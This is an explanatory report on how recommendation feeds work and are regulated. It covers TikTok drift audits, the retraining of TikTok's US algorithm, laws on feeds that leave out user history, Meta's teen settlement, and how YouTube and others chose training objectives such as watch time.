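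Simple arithmetic can simulate this loop. Suppose a woman likes half of the cooking videos and half of the politics videos she sees. On the first day, her feed happens to contain 60 cooking videos and 40 politics videos, so she likes 30 and 20. One simulation divides the next day's feed in proportion to her likes. A second squares the likes before dividing, to imitate a ranker that gives the leading topic more than its proportional share.

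| Cooking's share of the feed | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to likes | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| In proportion to squared likes | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

Under the milder rule, a chance imbalance on the first day becomes permanent, and the log seems to confirm that it reflects her preferences. Under the other rule, politics almost disappears by day 4, though she enjoys it as much as ever. Both results depend on counting likes without accounting for how many videos she was shown on each topic. Likes per video shown would be 50% for each topic, and the feed would even out. By day 4, however, the system would have only about four politics videos from which to calculate that rate.

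Real feeds involve other factors, including creators who make more of whatever gets views, so finding out whether a live platform behaves like this requires measuring it.

### An audit of drift on TikTok

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, March 2026), from a group at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia, is the most relevant test. It followed 68 automated accounts that used TikTok's website through servers in the United States. The topics were flat-earth beliefs, vaccination, climate change and US politics, with cooking as a neutral comparison. Each account had a fixed stance, such as for or against vaccines, except for four that accepted both sides of US politics.

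Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 suitable videos. After waiting a day, it spent about an hour a day in the main feed, for 15 days in most cases. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 classified each video from its description and audio transcript. If a video matched its interests, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, it skipped the video after a second or two. On 350 videos that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1 got the topic right at least 95% of the time and the stance at least 90%. The researchers had found those videos by searching, though, so the feed may have contained harder cases.

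The first 32 accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 videos on their polarising topic. Videos matching their interests soon made up about 70% of the feed, but nearly all of these were about cooking. After three days, the accounts watched another 25 videos on the polarising topic, but this had minimal effect.

Another 32 accounts started with the polarising topic alone, though they still watched and liked any cooking videos that turned up. Here the topics diverged:

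| Topic (eight accounts each) | Videos on the topic in 15 days | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few videos early on, then cooking |
| Flat earth | 735 | Rose at first; cooking led after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Stayed ahead of cooking, which held about a quarter |

Cooking videos seem to have taken over as in the simulated loop, since the accounts engaged with both kinds of video and one crowded out the other. But the loop alone would favour whichever topic got ahead, and these accounts had started with the polarising one, so something else must have helped cooking videos displace vaccine videos but not political ones.

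Popularity is an obvious possible explanation, but Pecher and colleagues doubt that it is enough, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and for US politics each had roughly 20 to 30 million uses. This comparison is weak evidence, since old hashtag totals don't measure how many new videos suit a given account. TikTok may also have demoted health and climate videos on purpose. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no matching accounts that stopped reacting, which would have helped to isolate the effect of the feedback loop.

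The study also found what looks like exploration, which is rarely observed from outside the company. On the politics accounts, relevant videos usually made up 80% to 90% of the feed, but dropped to about 20% towards the end of day 3 and again on day 6. New accounts may get more exploration than established ones, so these figures may not apply to long-time TikTok users.

Accounts interested in one political side mostly saw videos from that side, with no drift over time. The four accounts that liked both sides saw mostly left-leaning videos. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. This is weak evidence because it comes from four accounts over nine days in January 2026, and the researchers say that news events may explain the result. They cite several earlier studies that found TikTok favoured right-leaning content. Ibrahim,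 Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran a much larger audit during that campaign, with 323 experiments that also used automated accounts. The two audits covered different news and used different designs, so a difference between their results can't be attributed to a change in the algorithm.

### Retraining TikTok on American records

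That limitation matters because TikTok's new American operator has promised to change the training records. A US law required ByteDance to sell the service or face a ban, and a joint venture took it over on 22 January 2026. *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, an announcement on Silver Lake's website, says that Silver Lake, Oracle and the investment firm MGX each hold 15% and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. It also says that the venture will retrain the recommendation algorithm "on U.S. user data", but doesn't say whether it will use other data too.

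The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance. According to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026), the stated purpose of retraining it is to keep what Americans see free from outside manipulation. Retraining goes further than TikTok's earlier plan, Project Texas, which Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* describes as an effort to store US data locally and isolate it from ByteDance, because storing data in Texas or Virginia doesn't by itself change what a model learns from it.

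#### What new records can change

Fortune (2025) describes TikTok's algorithm as scoring each video on predicted user retention and time spent. If the venture keeps that objective, retraining can change the predictions, and so the order of the videos, but the system would still favour videos predicted to keep people watching.

The effect of retraining a model on one country's records depends on what the old model had already learned. Suppose 800 viewers abroad and 200 Americans have seen a cricket video, and 30% of the first group liked it but only 2% of the second. A model that can't distinguish the groups learns a like rate of 244 ÷ 1,000 = 24.4%. Retraining on the Americans alone lowers it to 2%, and the video drops out of American feeds. But if the old model used each user's country as an input, it could already have learned the 2% rate, and retraining would barely change its recommendations.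 Individual viewing histories can partly substitute for country data, since a model can learn from them to stop recommending cricket to a person who skips every cricket video.

Using only American records would also discard useful information. The venture promises its users a "global TikTok experience", so they will presumably keep seeing foreign videos. If a clip had a million views in Brazil, the American model would have no record of them and would start with as little viewing data as it has for any new upload.

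Retraining offers limited protection against manipulation because ByteDance's recommender shaped the existing American records. Critics of the old arrangement warned that ByteDance could remove pro-Uyghur videos. If the recommender had hidden such videos from Americans, the records would contain almost no reactions to them. A model retrained on those records would have little data to support recommending the videos, and weighting couldn't supply the missing reactions. The venture would need exploration, or records gathered after the old system was gone.

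Retraining also does not remove a rule outside the model, such as a penalty applied to the final score. The venture's safeguard against hidden rules is a source code review. In a letter to the venture, Senator Edward Markey (2026) cites a court declaration in which a Justice Department official said that TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. The official doubted that a review could show that the code served only harmless commercial purposes.

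#### What is known of its progress

Very little is public about which records the venture's model learns from. On 6 March 2026, the venture's general counsel told the White House that it was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm, which suggests the work was unfinished. Markey complained on 29 May that the venture had published neither a timeline nor a status update. He asked which models it would retrain, whether the data would include people's behaviour or only profile information, and when the new models would go into use.

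In July, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, said in its summary that the venture "has revised" the algorithm, as if the work were complete. The opinion treats this revision as a reason for saying that ByteDance did not develop the current app. But its only evidence for the revision is the March letter, which refers to "retraining, testing, and updating". The opinion doesn't mention a finished model or include a technical test of one.

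#### Looking for a change from outside

Within days of TikTok's U.S. takeover, some users said they couldn't post criticism of President Trump or of the immigration agency ICE, and others said political videos had vanished from their feeds. Researchers from New York University's Center for Social Media, AI, and Politics and several other universities checked these reports in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?*. They counted public posts from 1 to 29 January that contained political words such as "ice", "trump" and "epstein", and compared them with posts containing "recipe" and "oscar".

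Posts on all of these subjects fell almost to zero on 25 January and then recovered. Total views also fell sharply and began to recover. TikTok reported a server outage that day, during a winter storm that caused power cuts across the mid-Atlantic and the South. The outage is a much better explanation than political censorship, because posts about recipes fell along with posts about politics.

The analysis is good evidence against a large, lasting block on posts containing those words, but it provides little evidence about the retraining. It ends a week after the takeover, and in March the venture still described the retraining as under way. Total view counts also don't show who saw which videos, so the feed could have moved political videos from one group of people to another without changing the totals. The researchers add that a fall in anti-Trump posts could go undetected if pro-Trump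 posts with the same keywords replaced them, and they don't rule out a change to the core recommender.

Benjamin Guinaudeau told NPR that outsiders would notice if TikTok stopped showing any political content, but that subtler changes are "nearly impossible to detect" until TikTok gives researchers more data (Allyn, 2026).

Measuring the effect of retraining requires running the old and new models at the same time on comparable users, with the same objective and moderation rules. TikTok's operators could do that with an A/B test. Outsiders can clone accounts, as Kaplan and colleagues did, but they can't choose which model serves each clone. If they repeat an audit months later, they can't separate the effect of any new model from changes in the news and the available videos. No outsider has therefore been able to measure how much retraining has changed American feeds, or even determine whether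 a retrained model has reached them.

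## Feeds that leave out the user's history

Retraining a model on different records doesn't change which inputs it receives about each user. A designer can also remove inputs, from a single field such as age to the whole interaction history. Laws in Europe and the United States now push platforms towards feeds that don't use this history. How much removing an input achieves depends on whether the model can still get the same information from another source.

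### Deleting a field without deleting the information

Suppose a film service deletes its members' ages. A fifth of the members are over 60, and they are three times as likely as younger members to watch each of three old Westerns. Without her viewing history, the odds that a member is over 60 are 1 to 4. Each Western she has watched multiplies the odds by 3, provided that within each age group people choose the three films independently. If she has watched all three, the odds are 27 to 4, a probability of 87%.

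Real histories contain hundreds of such clues. In 2013, the psychologist Michal Kosinski and two colleagues trained models on the Facebook likes of about 58,000 American volunteers. Given one Black user and one white user, the models correctly identified which was which about 95% of the time.

A user's age or race can affect what a recommender shows even if the system never estimates either, because it can learn that people who watched certain films tend to click on certain images. This is the most likely explanation for the disputed Netflix thumbnails, if there was a pattern to explain. Axios' *The pitfalls of online personalization* (2018) reports that the thumbnail for *Like Father* showed two minor Black characters, though the film's stars are white. Quartz's *Why are black Netflix viewers seeing ads showing minor black characters* describes a white user whose thumbnails for two other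 productions showed mostly white cast members.

Netflix replied that it doesn't ask for members' race, but that did not rule out this explanation. The complaint was based on screenshots from people who had noticed something odd, and Netflix changes its images regularly, so nobody outside the company could tell how common the pattern was.

To settle the question, Netflix would need to know the race of at least a sample of its members. It could then compare the images that each group saw, and test whether a model could predict race from viewing history better than by guessing. A company that never collects users' race can't run either check. If the model could predict race, Netflix could remove that information only by dropping or distorting the viewing history, which it also needs to make accurate recommendations.

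### What replaces the history

A feed that ignores the user's history still has to order its items. Ana watched 80% of the chemist's sourdough video, 74% of the glacier lecture, 32% of the lawnmower race and 20% of the brothers' kitchen video. Suppose each of the four creators posts a new video, and everyone watches the same percentage of it as they did of that creator's earlier one. Ana follows the chemist and the lecturer, and the lecturer posted last.

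| Feed | Information about Ana | Rule for ordering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | Her viewing history | Percentage she is likely to watch | Chemist, lecture, race, brothers |
| Most popular | None | Average percentage that viewers watch | Brothers (58), race (53), lecture (49), chemist (48) |
| Chosen topic | She picks "baking" | Average percentage that viewers watch | Brothers, chemist |
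| Chronological | The accounts she follows | Time of posting | Lecture, chemist |

The popularity feed lists the videos in exactly the reverse order of Ana's personalised feed. Both feeds have the same objective, the percentage watched, so the difference comes entirely from leaving out her history. A topic feed lets her state an interest directly, but the system still has to rank the baking videos, and here it ranks them by popularity, which puts the brothers back on top.

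Besides dropping Ana's history, the chronological feed stops predicting how much she will watch and excludes everyone she doesn't follow. If she spent less time on it, nobody could tell which change was responsible. To isolate the effect of the history, a platform would have to compare the personalised feed with the popularity feed. The best-known field experiments used chronological feeds instead, so they tested the effect of switching off a whole ranking system.

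A chronological feed also depends on the user's past actions. It shows Ana posts from accounts she has chosen to follow, perhaps in response to recommendations.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the largest of these experiments in cooperation with Meta and reported it in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. For three months around the 2020 US election, they moved randomly chosen, consenting users from the default feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The samples had more than 20,000 people on each platform.

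The users who moved to a chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and did less there. Guess and colleagues found that these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. The increase in untrustworthy content is a good reason not to treat a chronological feed as a neutral baseline. Facebook's ranking included penalties for dubious sources as well as predictions of engagement, and a feed sorted by time may lose both.

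Despite these changes, the experiment found no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarisation. The participants had already been using the ranked feed, often for years, so the experiment could only show what happens when people stop using it. Many readers nevertheless took the result as evidence that feed algorithms don't affect politics.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching users in both directions between X's two feeds. In 2023, X let people choose between "Following", a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, and "For you", a ranked feed that also included posts from other accounts. Without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

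Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had started on the ranked feed and 1,206 on the chronological one. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who had to switch feeds and those who stayed.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
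| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the figures in the "on" column are statistically significant. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the ranking on had a small effect, moving people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by about 0.02, if anything in the same direction. The group that started on the ranked feed was three times as large as the other group, so the study would very probably have detected an equal and opposite effect from switching it off. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party didn't change in either group.

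The researchers used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts in the ranked and chronological versions of each participant's feed. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the ranked feed and 27% in the chronological feed, while political activists supplied 27% and 22% respectively. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed. The difference for liberal posts was smaller, at 33.0% compared with 32.0%.

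Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. The researchers found that, in the chronological feed, these participants would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Turning the ranking off doesn't undo those follows, so the chronological feed still reflects the user's history, much as a viewing history could reflect a user's race even when race is left out of the data.

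This explanation is plausible, but the study's design can't fully establish it. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But people who deliberately avoid a ranked feed may also differ in temperament, and may react differently when they get one.

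The results also don't show how much a user's history contributes to these effects, because the ranked feed differed from the chronological one in its inputs, its objective and the accounts it drew on, and the preferences of X's owner may have affected it too. A ranker with the same histories and a different objective might have promoted different posts. The study does show that the Facebook and Instagram result is weak evidence that ranking is harmless, since X's ranking also appeared to have no political effect when the researchers looked only at switching it off.

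### Laws that define a feed by its inputs

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each of their recommender systems, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The duty has applied to the first group of platforms since August 2023. TikTok's non-profiling option shows European users videos that are popular locally and around the world.

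Article 38 lets platforms keep the personalised feed as the default, so the article's effect depends heavily on how easily people can switch to the alternative. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the alternative on Facebook and Instagram easier to reach and to stop switching users back after they choose it.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act is stricter, but covers only people under 18. The legislature's reasons, in New York State Senate's *Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids act*, open with the tens or hundreds of thousands of data points that platforms process about each user. The definition follows from that concern. According to New York State Senate's *Section 1500 Definitions*, a feed counts as "addictive" if the platform uses any information linked to a person or her device to choose or order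 the posts she sees. A list of exceptions follows. If Ana were 15, the wording would apply to her possible feeds roughly like this:

- **Chronological.** This is exempt, because she asked for posts by those accounts and nothing else about her affects the order.
- **Most popular.** This falls outside the definition, because it uses no information about her.
- **Chosen topic.** This appears to be exempt if she picks "baking" afresh on each visit. If the platform saves her choice, it may be covered, because the exceptions for requested material mention particular posts, creators, pages and groups, but not topics.
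- **Based on the last five minutes.** This is covered even if the platform then deletes the data, because it depends on her earlier interactions with posts.

The law's wording also affects "not interested" buttons. A platform could hide a betting video, or everything by its creator, at a user's request. But showing her fewer betting videos by other creators would require inferring a preference from her reaction, which the exceptions don't seem to allow. Tech Policy Press' *Considering New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act* similarly interprets the definition as covering known interests and demographics as well as past engagement. Courts or regulators could interpret it more narrowly.

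New York's SAFE for Kids Act rules will require platforms to get verifiable parental consent before showing minors a feed based on their history. The attorney general issued the final rules on 28 July 2026, and they take effect on 25 January 2027 (Inside Privacy, *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*). The trade group NetChoice has sued on First Amendment grounds (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws*) and has asked a federal judge to block the rules before that date (*NetChoice sues to block New York's social media feed rules before January*, 2026).

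California's SB 976 (text on the legal site Counsel Stack) uses almost the same definition and also requires parental consent. MediaPost's *Tech Group Presses To Block Calif. Restrictions On Social Media Feeds* explains that the first phase covers only users whom a platform knows to be minors. From 2027, the restriction is due to cover everyone the platform hasn't reasonably determined to be an adult. That gives platforms a strong reason to check ages, since adults who don't pass the check would also lose the personalised feed.

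In September 2025, a federal appeals court held that NetChoice couldn't challenge California's feed restriction on behalf of its members, because the outcome depends on how each platform's feed works. Two months later, Google, YouTube and Meta filed their own suits, as PPC Land's *Google and Meta sue California over social media age restrictions law* reports.

In its complaint, Meta (2025) argues that its feeds reflect "expressive choices", like those of an editor. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that gave First Amendment protection to platforms' compilations of other people's posts. That case concerned platforms that apply their own content standards, and the Court expressly left open whether the protection covers feeds that respond only to what users do. A company's choice of inputs could therefore affect its constitutional protection, because a feed that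 depends on judgements about content resembles editing more than one that depends on clicks alone.

### Meta's settlement

On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to give teenagers the option of a non-personalised, chronological feed. This was one of the terms on which it settled, without admitting wrongdoing, a lawsuit by more than 50 attorneys general over harm to children on Instagram and Facebook. Meta also agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, about $5 billion of which depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting comparable terms, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026) reports that the judge entered final judgment the same day.

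The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the changes will come "within months". It lists a two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. Both apply to under-18s by default, and only a parent can lift them, but teenagers have to opt in to the new feed. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law complained to Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement leaves in place "default algorithms designed to keep kids from leaving the platforms".

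The X study partly supports this complaint. Only 24% of its participants had been using the chronological feed, although it was one tab away. The participants were adults, and teenagers may behave differently, but I expect a default to matter at least as much to people who have never asked for a change.

| Rule | Who is covered | Feed without history | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
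| EU, Article 38 | Users of very large platforms | Must be an option | In force |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | Default unless a parent consents | Due on 25 January 2027; NetChoice is suing |
| California, SB 976 | Known minors; from 2027, also users of undetermined age | Default unless a parent consents | Wider coverage due in 2027; companies sued in November 2025 |
| Meta settlement | Under-18s on Facebook and Instagram | Must be an option | Approved on 26 August 2026 |

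Just offering an option would not satisfy New York's rule. If the rule survives NetChoice's suit, Meta will have to do more in New York than the settlement requires.

### Should the law regulate inputs?

The best argument for regulating inputs is that people can check compliance. An inspector could open two accounts that follow the same people, watch only betting videos on one and only cooking videos on the other, and compare their chronological feeds. If the order differs, something other than the follow list and the time of posting is affecting it. Checking what a personalised ranker maximises is much harder, because many objectives could produce the same few hundred recommendations. Meta's settlement also provides for an independent auditor with access to internal data, who could trace which inputs the new feed uses.

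Some evidence also suggests that removing the ranked feed reduces use, which is what New York and California want. Time spent on Facebook and Instagram fell substantially, but on X, the drop in engagement when people switched the ranking off was small and not statistically significant. Both studies were of adults, and neither was designed to measure compulsive use.

If follow lists preserve the effects of earlier recommendations, a restriction may do more for a thirteen-year-old opening a first account than for a seventeen-year-old who has used a ranked feed for years. The older teenager would still get posts from accounts the old system helped her find. A platform could let her clear the list and start over, but none of these rules depends on how she found the accounts she follows.

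The main objection is that restricting a feed's inputs doesn't restrict what it maximises. A platform could rank videos by the average time people spend on them and show the same list to every teenager in New York without meeting the definition of an addictive feed. Ana would get the video of the brothers wrecking a kitchen, because other people watch more of it. But a feed that used her history to find videos she would later be glad to have watched would count as addictive, because the definition depends on where the information comes from, regardless of its purpose. Some reformers therefore propose regulating the objective instead.

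Other features can keep people scrolling without using personal data. Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's settlement doesn't address infinite scroll, which loads new posts as the user reaches the end of the page. A chronological feed can also have infinite scroll.

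## What "objective function" means in a recommender

In machine learning, the objective function is the formula that training minimises or maximises. People who write about recommenders also use the term for the event a model predicts, the score that orders the feed and the business metric that executives watch. A law that regulated a recommender's objective would therefore first have to define the term.

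| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss function | The formula for prediction error that training makes as small as possible | (seconds predicted − seconds watched)² |
| Target | The event or quantity a model predicts | A click, or seconds watched |
| Scoring formula | The rule that turns predictions into the number by which the system sorts items | Chance of a click × seconds watched after a click |
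| Launch metric | The figure that decides whether a company keeps a change | Total watch time in an A/B test |

### Doing well on one and badly on the next

Suppose a site can recommend three videos about a tennis match, and people respond to them like this:

| Video | People who click | Average seconds watched after a click | Seconds per impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fan talking in his bedroom, with a thumbnail of the match | 10% | 20 | 2 |
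| Match highlights | 5% | 200 | 10 |
| The whole match | 0.5% | 1,200 | 6 |

For a yes-or-no target such as a click, the usual loss function is cross-entropy. If the model predicts a click with probability p, the loss is −log p when the user clicks and −log(1 − p) when she doesn't. A prediction of 10% gives a loss of 2.30 after a click and 0.11 otherwise. Over many impressions, the average loss is lowest when p equals the true click rate, so a model that predicts 10%, 5% and 0.5% for these videos has the lowest loss it can get without knowing more about each viewer. But if the site ranks by those predictions, the fan in his bedroom still comes first, because a low loss means the model predicts clicks well, even if clicks are a bad target.

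Suppose a second model predicts, just as accurately, how long people watch after clicking. If the designers sort by that prediction alone, the whole match comes first, although 199 people in 200 don't click on it. If they multiply the two predictions, the highlights come first. The targets are the same in both cases, and only the scoring formula differs.

Engineers can check a click prediction against the log, but they can't check the combined score this way. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025) explains that people show satisfaction in different ways, so no single recorded signal is the correct answer. Companies therefore rely heavily on A/B tests, and the results can depend on how much of the site the tests measure.

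*Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a formula used at YouTube that includes each video's "lift", which is the predicted future satisfaction if the user clicks minus the predicted future satisfaction if she leaves the list without clicking. The subtraction matters because someone who ignores the suggestions beside a video may go to the homepage and find something better there. In an experiment, the engineers set the subtracted amount to zero. The suggestions' own contribution to the satisfaction metric rose by 0.2%, which would have looked like an improvement to a team that measured only its own page, but the metric for the whole platform fell by 0.46%.

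Training a model directly on the launch metric would avoid such conflicts, but it is rarely practical. Narayanan points out in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay that there is no good way to measure how one recommendation affects a long-term goal, whereas users react to each post immediately. An A/B test can show that a new ranker brought more people back next month, but not which of its billions of recommendations brought them back.

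### Where data and objective overlap

Watch time can be an input or a target. A recommender can use the twenty minutes of tennis Ana watched yesterday as an input when predicting a target, such as the number of seconds she will spend on the next video. Once she has watched that video, her actual watch time serves as the correct answer for training and as an input to later predictions. Designers can also use watch time in only one role, for example by using her viewing history to predict which videos she would rate highly.

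What a platform logs limits which objectives it can use. A platform that records clicks but not when people stop watching can't train a model to predict watch time. The available buttons also limit the objectives, because engineers can't train a model on new dislikes if viewers have no way to register them. According to PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026), YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts with a heart in June 2026.

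A missing record can also mislead. In the interview PPC Land describes, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, said his team took care that when a video had comments turned off, the system wouldn't treat the lack of comments as a lack of interest. The company also can't log some outcomes, such as whether Ana later regretted staying up to watch, unless it asks her.

### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

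In 2011, YouTube's engineers were training its recommender to maximise clicks. Cristos Goodrow, who had just taken charge of search and recommendations, described the results in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then try another video, and another. Each video that disappointed her added a view. YouTube also measured its success by views, so the launch metric went up as the searches got worse.

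On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its recommendations. Daily views fell by about 20% almost immediately. YouTube had to replace its launch metric along with the recommendation target, because if it had still judged launches by views, it would have had to reject the change. In October, YouTube announced that it was extending the approach to search results.

Accounts of the effect on viewing differ. YouTube said in a 2012 blog post that total time spent watching rose immediately. Business Insider cites a report that average watch time reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reports a much smaller increase, from 3.39 minutes per video in January to 3.95, and says total time on the site fell along with views. These figures, which probably cover different dates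 and measures, indicate that people were watching each video for longer but leave the size of the increase uncertain.

The change hurt the people who made misleading videos. One told Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. The change also suited YouTube's business, since people who watch for longer see more advertisements.

### Making a click model predict seconds

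*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes how YouTube implemented the new target. The ranking model predicted expected watch time per impression, counting an unclicked impression as zero seconds.

A few very long views can dominate training if the model minimises squared error, which is the obvious method. If the model predicts 10 seconds of watch time, an impression that nobody clicks has a squared error of 10² = 100, while a ten-minute view has a squared error of 590² = 348,100, as much as 3,481 unclicked impressions. YouTube instead adapted logistic regression, a standard method for predicting clicks. Logistic regression computes a number z from the input features and converts it into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The odds, p/(1 − p), equal e^z.

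The adaptation, weighted logistic regression, works as follows:

1. Multiply the loss for each clicked impression by T, the number of seconds the user watched. Give each unclicked impression a weight of 1.
2. Take N impressions that look identical to the model, of which k led to clicks. Their total loss is −ΣT × log p − (N − k) × log(1 − p), where ΣT is the total number of seconds watched.
3. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which requires ΣT/p = (N − k)/(1 − p).
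4. Rearranging gives the learned odds: p/(1 − p) = ΣT/(N − k).
5. The tennis highlights had 50 clicks in 1,000 impressions, averaging 200 seconds, so ΣT is 10,000. The odds are 10,000 ÷ 950, or about 10.5. The true average is 10,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10 seconds per impression.

YouTube's system therefore used e^z as its prediction in seconds and skipped the conversion to a probability. In this example, the probability would be 91%, which is useless as an estimate of clicks because only 5% of people clicked.

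The odds are too high because the denominator leaves out the clicked impressions. They equal the true average multiplied by 1/(1 − c), where c is the click rate.

| Click rate | Overestimate of watch time |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |

The blog post *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression* confirms this with simulated data. The learned and true values were almost identical at a click rate of 0.1%, but at 50% the model learned 12.6 when the true average was 6.3.

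The overestimate wouldn't affect the ranking if it were proportionally the same for every video, but it grows with the click rate, which varies. Suppose half the people who see a fourth tennis video click on it, and they watch for 16 seconds on average. Its true average is 8 seconds per impression, below the highlights' 10, but its learned odds are 8,000 ÷ 500 = 16, so it ranks well above them. At high click rates, the method again favours videos that attract clicks but don't hold attention.

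It fails completely in feeds such as TikTok's, where videos play automatically. Every impression counts as a click, so N − k is zero and the odds have no finite value. Some engineers avoid this by treating a rarer event, such as watching past a certain time, as the click. Algebraically, an exact fix is to add an unclicked copy of each clicked impression with a weight of 1. The denominator then becomes N, and the odds equal the true average at any click rate.

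Zheng, Chen and Niu (2025), who work at Tubi, argue in *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* that click prediction doesn't match the goals of a video service. They replaced it with a loss designed for quantities that are often zero and occasionally very large. Shaped's *Optimizing Video Recommendation Systems* reports that this raised Tubi's revenue by 0.4% and watch time by 0.15%, while a simpler conversion metric fell slightly. Tubi therefore had to decide which launch metric mattered more.

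Netflix also weights its training examples, but by more than viewing time. According to *GenRec* (2026), separate models estimate how strongly each kind of engagement is associated with long-term satisfaction. The ranking model still learns from what members chose, but Netflix multiplies each example's ranking loss by a weight based on those estimates.

### What watch time rewarded

Expected watch time favours long videos. If viewers watch a tenth of the chemist's forty-minute sourdough video and all of the brothers' ninety-second one, the chemist's video scores 240 seconds and the brothers' scores 90, even though nobody finished the chemist's.

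Some YouTube creators noticed the incentive and began making longer videos. YouTube replied in its 2012 post that this wouldn't necessarily work, because viewers might leave a video that dragged on. It added that its goal was to lengthen the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next. The model in the 2016 paper had a narrower target, the time spent on the recommended video itself.

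The best published evidence of a shift towards longer videos comes from Kuaishou. Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, found that impressions moved steadily towards longer videos over 11 months, which they attribute to the platform's goal of increasing watch time. They had no comparison group, so changes in what people uploaded or wanted could also have contributed. Their explanation is plausible, though, because people watched longer videos for more seconds in more than 20 billion records, and weighted logistic regression gives longer viewings more weight in training.

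To fix this, Zhan and colleagues changed the target. They grouped videos by length and trained a model to predict how each viewing would rank within its group. Four minutes of the chemist might rank near the bottom among forty-minute videos, while a complete viewing of the brothers would rank near the top among short ones. The system then converts the predicted rank back into seconds, so the longer of two videos with the same rank usually still scores higher. They consider this a real effect of length that the model should keep. Kuaishou adopted the method after it increased viewing in live tests.

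Critics inside and outside YouTube had a more serious complaint, that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports this complaint without figures. Goodrow offers some contrary evidence in a later post on YouTube's blog. When the company demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. If that is right, such videos reduced total watch time, and a ranker that promoted them for their long viewing times was failing by YouTube's own measure. The post doesn't describe how YouTube ran the comparison.

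### YouTube's objectives after 2016

A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company had changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", using surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. By 2019, it also had two new internal metrics: total time on YouTube, including time spent on comments, and "quality watch time", which the company had not finished defining. YouTube used such metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, including staff pay.

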